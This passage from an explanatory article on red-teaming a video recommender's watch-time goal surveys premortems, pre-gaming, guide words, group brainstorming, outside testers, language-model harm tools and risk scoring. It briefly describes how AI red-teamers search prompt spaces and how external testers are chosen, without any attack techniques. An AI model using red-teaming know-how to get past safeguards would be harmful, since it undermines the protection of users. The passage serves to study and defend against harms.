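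Other results are less favourable. In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a prompt to imagine the worst case. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons and solutions, but the numbers did not differ significantly. In a follow-up with 82 people and a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The premortem may help most when people have not had time to develop their own worries. For a red team, the difference in kind is at least as useful as the difference in number, because a second wording can add entries that the first one missed.

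In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer found a side effect. They ran a pilot and three preregistered studies with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

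Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure blamed it more on things they could not control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. When participants then had a chance to improve their results, such as by doing research or changing a prediction, the groups did not differ in whether they took it.

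These were individuals thinking about their own results, and luck does decide a good deal in sport. Colleagues might not let each other off so easily. A product team also has plenty of outsiders to blame, however. After a premortem on the video app, its list might read:

| What the team writes | What the team leaves out |
|---|---|
| Creators flooded the app with padded videos | The score rewarded padding |
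| Parents did not set time limits | The goal counted a child's minutes at 2 a.m. in full |
| The press ran a scare story | The figures in the story were correct |
| Advertisers lost patience | The company charged them for videos playing in empty rooms |

Everything in the left-hand column could be true, and the team could agree on all of it without changing the goal. To counter this, a facilitator can ask anyone who names an outside cause to finish the sentence "and our goal contributed to this by...". If nobody can finish it, the entry is probably a general business risk and belongs on another list.

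Outside causes can still be useful, as a real software team's premortems show. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe two premortems by their own six-person team. The team was designing a tablet service to connect people with little computer experience to a human tutor by video. The premortem on the tutoring session produced 17 failures, and the one on borrowing and returning the tablet produced 13. The team regarded some failures, such as a Zoom outage or no mobile signal, as largely outside its control. Others involved borrowers who broke the tablet and hid the damage, or librarians who made it sound difficult to use.

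The team treated these as design problems. It planned messages telling users that a fault was temporary and that they hadn't caused it, and a demonstration mode for librarians. Of its 33 proposed solutions, 15 were new to everyone on the team. The study had no comparison group, and the facilitator was a premortem researcher who co-wrote the paper, so this is more an encouraging example than a test. The same approach would work for the video app, with separate premortems for opening it, watching and trying to stop.

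Whether a premortem changes what people do next is less clear. In field exercises with 52 army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military method of evaluating a plan. The results were less encouraging in *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), which studied ten teams, 68 people in all, at the start of a year-long project. The teams averaged 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons was excessive complexity, which was entirely their own doing, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

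### Pre-gaming

In a premortem, the team looks at the future from its own point of view and may list video makers as one cause among many or leave them out. In pre-gaming, the team focuses on the video makers. Manheim considers pre-gaming closely related to the premortem and warns that people often do such exercises poorly.

It is mainly aimed at perverse incentives, one of his four causes of metric failure, and there are good reasons to give these a prompt of their own, as Johnson's school lesson does. The app's model learned from videos that people made before minutes counted, so it reveals little about how creators will respond once they do. A trial on a small share of viewers won't reveal much either, because it barely affects creators' income and so gives them little reason to change. Until the goal has been in use for some time, a team can only imagine how creators will respond or ask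 them.

The prompt works best if it gives people a motive: "You have 40,000 subscribers, and your rent depends on minutes. What do you upload on Monday?" Somebody will suggest padding, and somebody else may think of a ten-hour recording of rain for sleeping. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of starting the recording and it then plays for 300 minutes, it scores 15, ten times as much as the 40-minute documentary in the earlier example. Its audience is asleep for most of that time. A less scrupulous creator might buy a rack of phones and play the same channel on them all night.

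Employees can game a metric too. Manheim says they almost always analyse the system that measures them. If bonuses at the video app depended on average minutes, someone might shorten the pause before the next video starts, which would probably raise the average without improving the recommendations.

Once a team knows the likely tricks, it can improve the metric or attach conditions to the reward. Manheim cautions that the conditions should not dictate exactly how people do their work. Measuring teachers by hours in the classroom discourages lesson planning, but requiring a set amount of every useful activity takes away their freedom to choose what their own students need. On the video app, a 20-minute limit would remove the rain recording but also the documentary. Counting only the minutes shortly after a viewer touches the screen would be a narrower fix, though creators would soon start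 telling viewers to tap the screen.

Adding a second measure helps only if the same trick doesn't raise both. The rack of phones would raise the number of completed videos as easily as the number of minutes. Secrecy is another option when pre-gaming finds a weakness the team can't remove, but Manheim expects it to become less effective as people receive rewards and work out what earned them. Secrecy is also hard to maintain if a platform publishes its formula, as X does.

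### A person, a time and a reason for opening the app

Pre-gaming draws attention to opportunists, but many people are harmed even when nobody is gaming the platform. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bias in the testing of large language models. It argues that AI red-teaming inherited from security the idea that harm comes from a hostile actor, and that this idea sidelines the everyday vulnerabilities of different users.

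Researchers interviewed 22 people who create or reuse the collections of prompts with which developers test language models. Twenty of them saw red-teaming as an open-ended search through a vast space of possible prompts, where success means covering more of the space or getting more attacks through. Nineteen focused on single prompts instead of longer conversations. The researchers conclude that this way of thinking about risk overlooks the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. They want evaluations to centre on the context of use and to draw on experts in the relevant field when defining harm.

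The study gives arguments for this recommendation but did not test it. All the interviewees had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. Interviews can show how people think about their work, but not which kind of prompt would help them find more problems. The study also doesn't cover recommenders, but the comparison still seems fair because asking "what could go wrong with watch time?" is also an open-ended search, and judging one recommendation by itself is like judging a chatbot on one reply.

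A situated scenario gives the group a specific person to follow, for example: "A man whose wife died in March opens the app at ten in the evening, wanting company. He watches a video about grief to the end. What does the app show him next, and what does it show him in a month?" The formula would probably offer him more videos about grief, since he watches them through. No single video needs to be harmful, and their makers may have meant well. The earlier list already included a narrower feed, but it sounded like a matter of taste, and the widower's case shows how it could hurt someone. Each scenario covers only one kind of person, though, so if the staff take all their scenarios from their own lives, they will miss people who live differently.

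### Guide words from chemical plants

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team divides the design of a plant into sections and states what each section should do. It then combines a short list of guide words with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. When the team combines "reverse" with "flow", for instance, it considers liquid running back from a reactor into a storage tank. For each deviation that could happen, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The routine is deliberately tedious, as it takes people through possibilities they would otherwise dismiss or never think of.

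A product team can do the same with the written description of a goal. For the video app, four guide words might lead to these entries:

| Guide word | Deviation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| More | A few viewers watch for nine hours a day | Compulsive viewing by a minority raises the average |
| Less | Fewer people open the app | The average rises because light viewers have left |
| Reverse | Long viewing is a sign of frustration | A cook sits through a whole video to find one oven temperature |
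| Other than | Someone other than the account's owner is watching | A toddler borrows a parent's phone, and the model learns the toddler's tastes |

The "less" row is the least obvious. If an app has 100 daily users, of whom 80 watch for 10 minutes and 20 watch for 100, the average is 28 minutes. If half of the light viewers stop using the app, the remaining 60 people average 40 minutes. Total viewing has dropped from 2,800 minutes to 2,400, yet the staff's chosen measure has improved by 43 per cent. A group answering an open question could easily miss this, because people don't expect a measure of success to improve when users leave.

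Guide words have their own weaknesses. They work only on what the description contains, so the stranger in the humiliating clip will not come up unless the description mentions people who appear in videos. Some combinations are nonsense. Applying four words to the roughly sixty terms in X's formula would also produce about 240 questions, so a team would do better to apply them only to the terms that are about to change.

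No published trial appears to have tested guide words on a recommender's goal. The nearest evidence is from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, where EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years. The premortems identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. Project teams there usually follow the premortem by reviewing each part of the work, such as design or testing, using guide lists and risk topics. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74 per cent) came from premortems and the rest from these later reviews.

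This doesn't show that the premortem is three times as good, because it came first and so collected the obvious risks, and the teams knew more about their projects by the time of the later reviews. More importantly, the late additions included about the same proportion of serious risks as the premortem lists, so a team that had stopped after the premortem would have missed some serious ones. EFCOG recommends doing both. Bettin and colleagues likewise suggest combining individual brainstorming with a ready-made list of risk types, because a premortem can't be guaranteed to find every risk and a standard list may not fit a new kind of project.

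It makes sense to keep the guide words until last, because people who have just read a list are likely to give answers that resemble it. If they write down their own answers first, they can still add to them afterwards. For the video app, the facilitator could start with the silent premortem, go on to pre-gaming and two or three scenarios, and finish with the guide words. The note-taker should record which question prompted each risk. After several sessions, the company would know which wordings were worth the time on its own products. No platform seems to have published such a record.

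## Who takes part, and whether they work alone, together or with a language model

Even a well-worded question can produce a short list if people answer it aloud, one at a time. People usually produce more ideas in total when they work separately. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, had claimed the opposite in 1957, that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists tested his claim by comparing real groups with the same number of people working separately, whose answers they pooled after removing repeats. In the first such test, the people working separately produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 of these experiments. Separate work produced more ideas in 18, and the four that found no difference all used pairs.

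This research is about brainstorming in general, on topics such as unemployment and television, rather than recommenders. But a team listing the risks of a goal faces the same choice between talking and writing.

### Waiting for a turn

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why groups do worse. People in a group might leave the effort to others, fear looking foolish, or lose ideas while someone else is talking.

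In the first experiment, 48 schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Some sat in fours around a table and others sat in separate rooms. To discourage coasting, the researchers told half the boys that their individual output would count. This raised the average for a group at a table from 24 ideas to 32. But under the same instruction, four boys in separate rooms produced 84 between them, so coasting could explain only a small part of the gap. The separate boys also had more good ideas, as rated for originality and feasibility, with about 13 between them compared with three for the groups.

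Fear of judgement also greatly reduced the number of ideas. Psychology students working alone produced about 47 ideas on a topic in private, but only about 26 when they believed that judges were listening behind a mirror or that future classes would watch them on video. A product team may also get fewer ideas if it records the session or lets the executive who proposed the goal sit in. Yet when Diehl and Stroebe put the same pressure on groups and on people working alone, the number of ideas they produced still differed widely.

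The fourth experiment pointed to waiting to speak as the main cause. Students, again in groups of four, suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some of those in separate rooms had a panel of lights that showed when another member was talking, and they could speak only when all the lights were off.

| Arrangement | Had to wait for others | Could hear others | Average ideas from four people |
|---|---|---|---|
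| Together around a table | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Students who could not hear the others still produced less than half as many ideas when they had to wait for the lights. The groups at the table talked for only 73 per cent of the session, so they had not run out of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which may stop them from developing new ones, and that writing the ideas down could help. Each arrangement had only three groups, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of the effect agrees with most of the earlier experiments.

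The loss of ideas from working together tends to be greater in larger groups, and when people speak into a recorder instead of writing. *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) found that people working separately also had more original ideas. Originality matters to a red team because someone will mention obvious problems, such as addiction and clickbait, however the session is run.

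Whether working in a group also harms a premortem is less clear. In a second experiment with the password plan, Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do a premortem either alone or with a stage where they worked together on reasons and solutions. They expected the group version to lower confidence in the plan further, but found no significant difference in confidence or understanding, and concluded that working in a group had done no harm. With so few students, they could easily have missed a modest difference. They also did not compare the number of reasons, which is where the brainstorming experiments found the loss.

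### Writing first, then pooling

The US Army teaches a routine that puts off the waiting until everyone has something on paper. It appears as "1-2-4-Whole Group" in UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook*, the manual of the army's school for red teamers at Fort Leavenworth:

1. The facilitator asks one well-defined question. Each person writes down an answer before hearing anyone else's, which can take a few minutes or a whole night.
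2. People discuss their answers in pairs for about ten minutes and add or combine ideas.
3. Each pair joins another pair and does the same, while also looking for biases and missing information.
4. Everyone meets to discuss what they have discovered and how their view of the issue has changed.

In a group of eight, everyone can work at once in the first step. Four people can talk at once in the second step, two in the third and only one in the last. People wait longest for a turn in the last step, after they have written down their first ideas.

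The handbook includes no test of the routine, but research supports the order of the steps. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of experiments, reports that having to take turns interferes with thinking, and that seeing each other's ideas may help people once they no longer have to wait their turn.

To adapt the routine for listing risks, the note-taker should copy everyone's first sheet before the pairs begin, then add whatever the conversations produce. The army uses the routine partly to refine and merge ideas, so a risk that only one person understands could disappear in the first conversation. For example, if an engineer on the video app writes "flood warnings are too short to rank" and her partner, who sells advertising, would rather talk about sponsors, the pair may well report something about sponsors instead.

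In a variation described in the same handbook, each group of four sends an "emissary" to another group to explain its thinking and bring back comments. This would suit a company whose data scientists, moderators and sales staff rarely meet, because each group could finish its own list before hearing the others' concerns.

### Critics who mean it

Some teams appoint one member as devil's advocate to argue against the plan. The army handbook recommends this, preferably using someone with experience of red-teaming. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research, groups performed better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on experts and nobody argued.

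The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed critic could replace a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how she and her students tested this. Participants had to agree on damages for an injured person, and all of them favoured a low award. They sat behind partitions and read on-screen messages that seemed to come from the rest of the group but were scripted. In one version, a member sincerely argued for a high award. In another, the same member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

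Participants who faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried to make an appointed critic more convincing. Groups discussed a management problem, and some knew that their devil's advocate really believed the arguments, but this made no difference. Only sincere dissent that nobody had assigned led people to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones.

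The two sets of findings are compatible, since an appointed critic could be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's experiments also measured how criticism affected the people who heard it, not whether the critic was right. If a devil's advocate points out that the formula rewards padded videos, the risk belongs on the list even if her colleagues think she is only playing a part. Her lack of conviction will matter more when somebody has to persuade them to change the formula.

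A harder objection applies to red-teaming as a whole. Every member of a red team has been told to criticise, so the criticism may not be sincere. The article in Spirituality & Health mentions a competitive form of red-teaming among the attempts to improve on the devil's advocate, and says such role-playing often lacks authenticity. A premortem is also a kind of role-play, but its defenders can point to Klein's class, in which several people already doubted the agenda and needed only an invitation to say so. On that view, the exercise gives people cover to voice doubts they already hold. Still, colleagues can't tell from a list which entries the contributors believe.

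A facilitator can deal with this by having people mark the risks that would make them vote against the goal if the decision were theirs. The facilitator can also invite someone who opposed the goal before the exercise, such as an engineer who argued against it in an earlier meeting, to speak for herself, but should not call her the devil's advocate.

### Who sees which risks

Even sincere participants cannot raise risks that none of them is able to notice. The team that owns a goal knows the formula best but has the most to lose by criticising it. Colleagues from other teams have less at stake, but they probably live and work much as the first team does.

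The best evidence that outsiders notice different things comes from algorithm audits, in which people feed a system many inputs and look for patterns in its output. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that expert audits of products such as search engines and translation software often miss serious problems that ordinary users quickly detect after launch. However, these users were reacting to finished systems, and they could not try out a goal in the same way.

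In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied what teenagers can contribute by inviting 17 people aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions. The teenagers used what they already knew. One who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated garment were not recognisable, and one who loved sharks spotted the wrong species. Two girls at separate tables both tried the phrase "brain rot", which one chose because only people her age used it.

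Halfway through, the teenagers had a 15-minute lesson on bias. The share of their inputs about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, then rose from 11 per cent to 48 per cent, while the share that checked facts fell from 17 per cent to 5 per cent. Solyst and colleagues regard the increase as a sign of deeper understanding, and it probably is, but it also shows how strongly a briefing can influence what people test. A red team that starts with a talk on addiction should expect most of its answers to be about addiction. Background material beyond the description of the goal can wait until people have written their first answers.

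The teenagers also gave each other ideas. Just before the 2024 election, one asked the image generator for a "future president" and gasped when it showed one of the candidates, which led the others to try election prompts too. Friends and siblings did this most, which suggests that sharing ideas works better when people are at ease with each other.

Solyst and colleagues had no adult comparison group, so their study can't show which of these problems adults would have missed. Most of the teenagers also had some computing experience. *Learning AI Auditing*, by Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, comes closer to a comparison because the researchers checked the teenagers' findings against their own. Over two weeks, 14 people aged 14 and 15 audited the image model behind TikTok's filters, studying how it changed people's apparent race, gender and age when it depicted different occupations. Their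 counts differed slightly from the researchers', but the conclusions were similar. The teenagers themselves chose to look at age, which professional audits rarely do.

These teenagers identified a new kind of problem and were about as reliable as the experts on the familiar ones, though they had a lot of support. The study covered TikTok's filters, not its feed, and neither group of teenagers had to criticise a goal. Johnson asks teenagers to do that in a lesson, but gives no results.

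Another overlooked group is the company's own staff. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating the harms of biased AI, charts harms separately for different roles. The harms that came up most often for developers of a system that diagnoses disease were to their own health and well-being, from the strain of building and maintaining it, while for developers of a hiring system they were extra work and lost opportunities. The earlier watch-time list had rows for viewers, creators, third parties, society and the company, but none for employees. A moderator would probably have noticed the gap, because if a three-minute video becomes an eight-minute one, somebody may have to watch all eight minutes to check it.

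No published study appears to have given the same recommender goal to all these kinds of people and compared their lists. The entries below are guesses for the invented video app.

| Participant | What they know | A risk they might add |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who owns the goal | Where the predictions are weak | The model has no viewing history for a new creator, so it plays safe and ranks them low |
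| Colleague in customer support | What people complain about | Parents can't work out how to turn autoplay off |
| Video maker | What pays the rent | Sponsors will want 20-minute videos, which one person can't make every week |
| Moderator | What people try to hide | A rule-breaking scene in minute 37 escapes notice |
| Teenager | What happens at school | Some of the extra minutes come from phones under desks |
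| Viewer in a country where mobile data is expensive | What an hour of video costs | Autoplay uses up a family's data for the month |

AI companies already choose outside testers for their differences. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, say that the right mix of testers may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. OpenAI looked for knowledge of fields such as natural science and cybersecurity when testing the language model GPT-4, while experience of misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. Staff usually decide first what to test, because they know the system, and outsiders then widen or sharpen the choice. The paper is OpenAI's own description of how it tests models and does not compare what different testers found.

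Ahmad and colleagues concede that outside testing may be impractical when it would expose intellectual property. The problem is probably worse for goals, because a planned change to a ranking formula is a commercial secret. However, a video maker can give useful feedback without seeing the formula's weights if they are told, for example, "From March, you will earn more the longer people watch."

Such people are easier to include if, as the brainstorming research suggests, separate answers lose nothing when somebody pools them later. A viewer in Lagos can then write hers at home, in her own language, and a moderator on the night shift doesn't have to attend a meeting at noon. Writing separately also spares them from speaking in front of people with power over them. A creator whose income depends on the platform may not want to tell its head of product that the new goal is a bad idea, so the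 note-taker should leave names off the list.

### Language models that suggest harms

A language model can also take part, and its suggestions won't be affected by having a manager in the room. Several research tools already use automation to suggest harms, and *RiskLens* (2026) describes how the best-known ones work. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of harm to particular groups of people, based on a description of how someone plans to use an AI system. Farsight works inside the software a developer uses to draft a prompt. It finds reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt, then proposes uses, affected people and harms for the developer to edit. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, summarises them and sorts them into categories.

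AHA! produces invented cases, while BLIP reports what people have already written about. BLIP is therefore a good check for known failures, but it is less likely to help with a new kind of goal.

The user studies were encouraging but small. *BLIP* (2024) found that computer scientists considered more, and more varied, consequences with its catalogue than when they relied on their own knowledge or an online search. In a second study, six researchers each found several consequences that they judged relevant to their own projects, in less than 15 minutes on average.

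The evaluation of *Farsight* (2024) collected 895 different harms from 42 participants, who wrote some themselves and selected others from the tool's suggestions. The entries in the published sample vary in usefulness. One is that an email summary could cut out a crucial part of the message, which an engineer can test. Another is that AI "can be culturally blind", which applies to almost any product and gives an engineer nothing specific to test. People write vague entries too, so vagueness doesn't prove that a machine wrote an entry.

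*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) uses memorable stories to engage staff who see no reason to take part in responsible-AI work. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) reviewed eight earlier tools, found that all of them were designed for individuals, and focused on teams instead.

### Teams with and without a model

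Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops in which 54 people acted as developers and listed a product's benefits, its risks and ways to reduce those risks. Six teams worked on a companion chatbot and four on a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half of the teams could use GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in a panel beside their shared board.

In an early version of the tool, the model added its own ideas every five to seven minutes. People who tried it found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". In the final version, the model contributed only when the team wanted it to. It could give hints, refine ideas, look up real incidents or sort the notes into groups.

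Teams with the model listed 48 per cent more items for the chatbot, counting risks, benefits and remedies together. Risks alone increased by 20 per cent, from 80 to 96. For the kidney system, risks increased from 42 to 46. Judges who worked in law or AI engineering rated these teams' chatbot risks as somewhat more plausible and more severe, but no more original. The teams' risks for the kidney system were more specific to the product, but otherwise about the same.

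These differences come from very few teams. The chatbot comparison had three teams with the model and three without, and each pair used a different brainstorming method. The kidney comparison had two of each. One talkative person could account for a gap of four risks. The workshops took place in the summer of 2025, and language models have improved greatly since then, so the weak result on a specialist subject may be out of date.

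The kinds of risk listed may matter more than how many there are. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the model's were mostly about the limits of AI models. This was an impression from reading the lists, not a count. If models show the same pattern when assessing optimisation goals, it is a serious weakness. For the video app, such a model would list inaccurate predictions as a risk, but might include less about viewers who watch for hours every night, exactly as predicted, and regret it.

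A language model can also make a team too comfortable. After the chatbot workshops, people who had used the model were less anxious about the product than those who had not, and more willing to recommend it to a friend or relative. Their teams had listed more risks, but also more remedies and more than twice as many benefits (68 against 29), so their more favourable view may have been reasonable. But a red team is partly meant to unsettle people, and in the premortem experiments a fall in confidence counted as success. A team that wants criticism should therefore have the model suggest only risks.

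It also matters when people use the model. Teams mostly turned to it when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said that under pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". Others didn't want to use it until they had their own ideas, and one worried that it would stop them from thinking of different ones. As with group discussion, the solution is for people to write their own answers first. After pooling them, they can give the model the one-page description of the goal and the list so far, and ask what is missing. Govers and colleagues likewise included the contents of the board in their prompts to reduce repetition.

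Each suggestion should include who would be harmed and how the formula would cause the harm. The team should add it to the list only if one of them can explain that mechanism without looking at the screen. The model can also take over chores such as transcribing and grouping notes, which the participants were glad to give up. The note-taker still has to check the groups, because a model might file the tired schoolchild under "lost sleep", a label that doesn't show who was harmed.

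Fewer than a quarter of the ideas in the workshops came directly from the model, and the model didn't write any list on its own. The study therefore can't show whether a list written only by a model would be broader or more repetitive than a human one. A company could test this for its own goals in an afternoon. It would give a model only the one-page description, mix the model's risks with the team's, and hand them to a colleague who doesn't know which is which. The colleague would mark duplicates and cross out any risk that applies equally to other video apps. The company could then count how many risks were left from each source.

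## Judging a list: ranking the risks and estimating what was missed

Counting the risks that pass a colleague's check doesn't show which ones deserve attention, or how many serious ones everybody missed. A thorough exercise will produce a long list of small problems if the goal is harmless, and a careless one may still find the flaw that should stop the launch.

The evidence on both questions comes mostly from studies of hospitals, software inspection and usability testing (looking for features that make a product hard to use). None of these studies involved red-teaming a recommender's goal, so applying their results to that task is an extrapolation.

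### Merging duplicates

Before anyone can rank the risks, the note-taker has to decide which entries describe the same risk. Usability researchers do this when they compare lists from different evaluators, and how they match the descriptions determines how much the lists seem to overlap. Hornbæk and Frøkjær observed that matching had received little attention in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008). Hornbæk has also proposed treating matching as a way to make sense of the problems, without assuming that a correct match exists.

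A workable rule for a red team is to merge two entries if the same change to the goal would fix both. On the invented video app, "autoplay runs in empty rooms" and "advertisers pay for videos nobody watches" would both disappear if the app stopped counting unattended minutes. "Lost sleep" and "less time with the family" both come from long viewing, but discounting the minutes after midnight would mainly help with sleep, so they should stay separate.

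### Rating likelihood and severity

The simplest way to rank risks is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this a risk matrix and note that some AI developers include basic ones in their safety frameworks. A team would look first at the risks that are both likely and severe.

Failure mode and effects analysis, which comes from the aerospace and car industries, adds a third rating. A team maps a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail, and rates every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. A 10 for detectability means nobody is likely to notice the failure. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get a priority score of up to 1,000. The ratings below are guesses for three entries from the watch-time list.

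| Risk | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers pad short guides | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |
| A clip humiliates a stranger | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Viewers lose sleep | 6 | 9 | 3 | 162 |

Padding is only a nuisance, but it would happen constantly and appear as success in the app's figures. Humiliation is rarer but could ruin someone's life, and the logs contain nothing about the person in the clip. Lost sleep gets a low rating for difficulty of detection because the app records when people watch.

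According to these scores, a slow answer about a tap matters as much as a public humiliation, and both matter more than lost sleep. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the arithmetic is wrong because it treats ranks as quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 8 to 9 may be much bigger than the step from 3 to 4. If the team renamed the top two severity ratings 20 and 21, the stranger's score would jump from 216 to 480, even though nobody's opinion of any harm had changed.

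A small disagreement about ratings can also change some scores much more than others. Adding one point to the severity of padding raises its score by 72, while adding one point to the severity of humiliation raises its score by only 24. If a cautious rater made both changes, padding would move ahead of humiliation. Very different risks also often tie, because the multiplication can produce only 120 different scores. Scores of 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations of ratings.

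A hospital example shows this can matter in practice. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, gave 400 points to coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily (5 × 8 × 10) but only 360 to overriding a failed dose check, which had a severity of 9 (9 × 4 × 10). The centre also ranked the failures by severity, using the other ratings only to break ties, and this reversed the order of the two. For the video app, the same method would put humiliation first, lost sleep second and padding last. Its drawback is that it always ranks a remote risk with a severity of 9 above a near-certain one with a severity of 8.

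The detectability rating causes a further problem on a platform. In a factory, a visible fault is less dangerous because an inspector who spots a faulty part can usually throw it away, but a company that sees teenagers watching at 2 a.m. may do nothing. If the team left detectability out, lost sleep would score 54 and the other two 27 each. The team should give a low rating for detectability only if somebody has promised to act on the figures.

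Multiplication makes sense when the numbers are real quantities. If 200,000 viewers each lose half an hour of sleep a night, together they lose 100,000 hours a night. The team can compare that with the hours lost under another version of the goal. To compare it with a stranger's humiliation, the team would first have to decide how many hours of sleep the humiliation is worth. It is more honest to show the separate ratings side by side and to discuss every risk above an agreed severity, however unlikely it seems.

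Ratings depend heavily on who gives them. At the British centre, staff first rated 34 possible failures individually, and for half of these, at least one of the three ratings varied by more than five points. They then discussed those failures and agreed on scores. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, the highest priority score that each rater gave to any failure ranged from 90 to 420. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* (2026) advises against comparing scores from separate groups. Red-team members should first rate privately, as the radiotherapy staff did, because a wide disagreement may mean that one person knows something the others don't. For example, a moderator who has dealt with humiliating clips might rate them 9, while an engineer rates them 3.

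Even if teams agreed on their ratings, the ratings could still be inaccurate. Shebl and colleagues compared the scores from two hospital teams with reports of real incidents involving the same two antibiotics. The teams gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7, but staff had reported the matching incidents as causing minor harm or none. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the reports mostly listed them as likely to recur about once a year. The teams may have imagined the worst case each time. Staff also don't report every incident, so the reports are an imperfect standard.

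Rating risks also takes time. During a six-month trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, hospital staff proposed 19 topics for assessment but completed only eight, and dropped seven for lack of time. A product team with 40 risks might do better to sort them roughly into high, medium and low, and rate only the high ones in detail.

### Five measures of an exercise

Ranking the entries doesn't show whether the exercise was any good. A company choosing between two methods could compare them in five ways:

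- **Count** is the number of distinct risks after merging.
- **Novelty** is how many of them the company had not already written down.
- **Plausibility** is whether an informed judge can follow the route from the goal to the harm.
- **Coverage** is the share of all the real problems that the list includes.
- **False alarms** are entries that turn out not to be problems.

The number of risks on a list is the easiest measure of its quality to take, but the least useful. *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* argues that studies also need to assess what the problem descriptions contain. Counting risks is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law. If a manager praises the longest list, people can split "lost sleep" into separate risks for teenagers, parents and night-shift workers without noticing anything new.

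Before the exercise, the company can have staff write down the risks they already know about, then use that record to measure novelty. To assess plausibility, it can use judges who don't know where each entry came from, as Gallop and colleagues did in their torpedo experiment. Coverage and false alarms are harder to measure because they depend on what actually happens.

Better coverage can also bring more false alarms. Suppose ten serious problems emerge during the video app's first two years. One method had listed 24 risks, including six of the ten, and another had listed ten risks, including five. The first has better coverage (60 per cent against 50) but more false alarms (18 against five). If checking a risk takes an engineer a day, the first method takes 14 extra days to catch one more problem. That would be worthwhile if the problem was children's sleep, but perhaps not if it was padded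 guides.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Before launch, nobody knows how many real risks there are, but two independent lists allow a rough estimate. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked.

Suppose two teams red-team the same goal without talking to each other. Team A lists 18 risks and team B lists 15, with nine in common. Team B has found nine of team A's 18 risks, or half. If team B is equally good at finding all the other risks, its 15 entries are also half of the total, so there are 30:

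estimated total = 18 × 15 / 9 = 30

Together the teams have found 18 + 15 − 9 = 24 different risks, which leaves an estimated six that both missed.

This figure is less certain than it looks. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) gives a more careful formula for two people who each try to find everything. For these numbers, it gives an estimate of about eight missing risks, with a standard deviation of about six, so the true number could easily be two or 14. The estimate is more certain when the two lists overlap heavily. In one literature review that Webster and Kemp describe, two searchers found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common. The formula puts the number missed at about four, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

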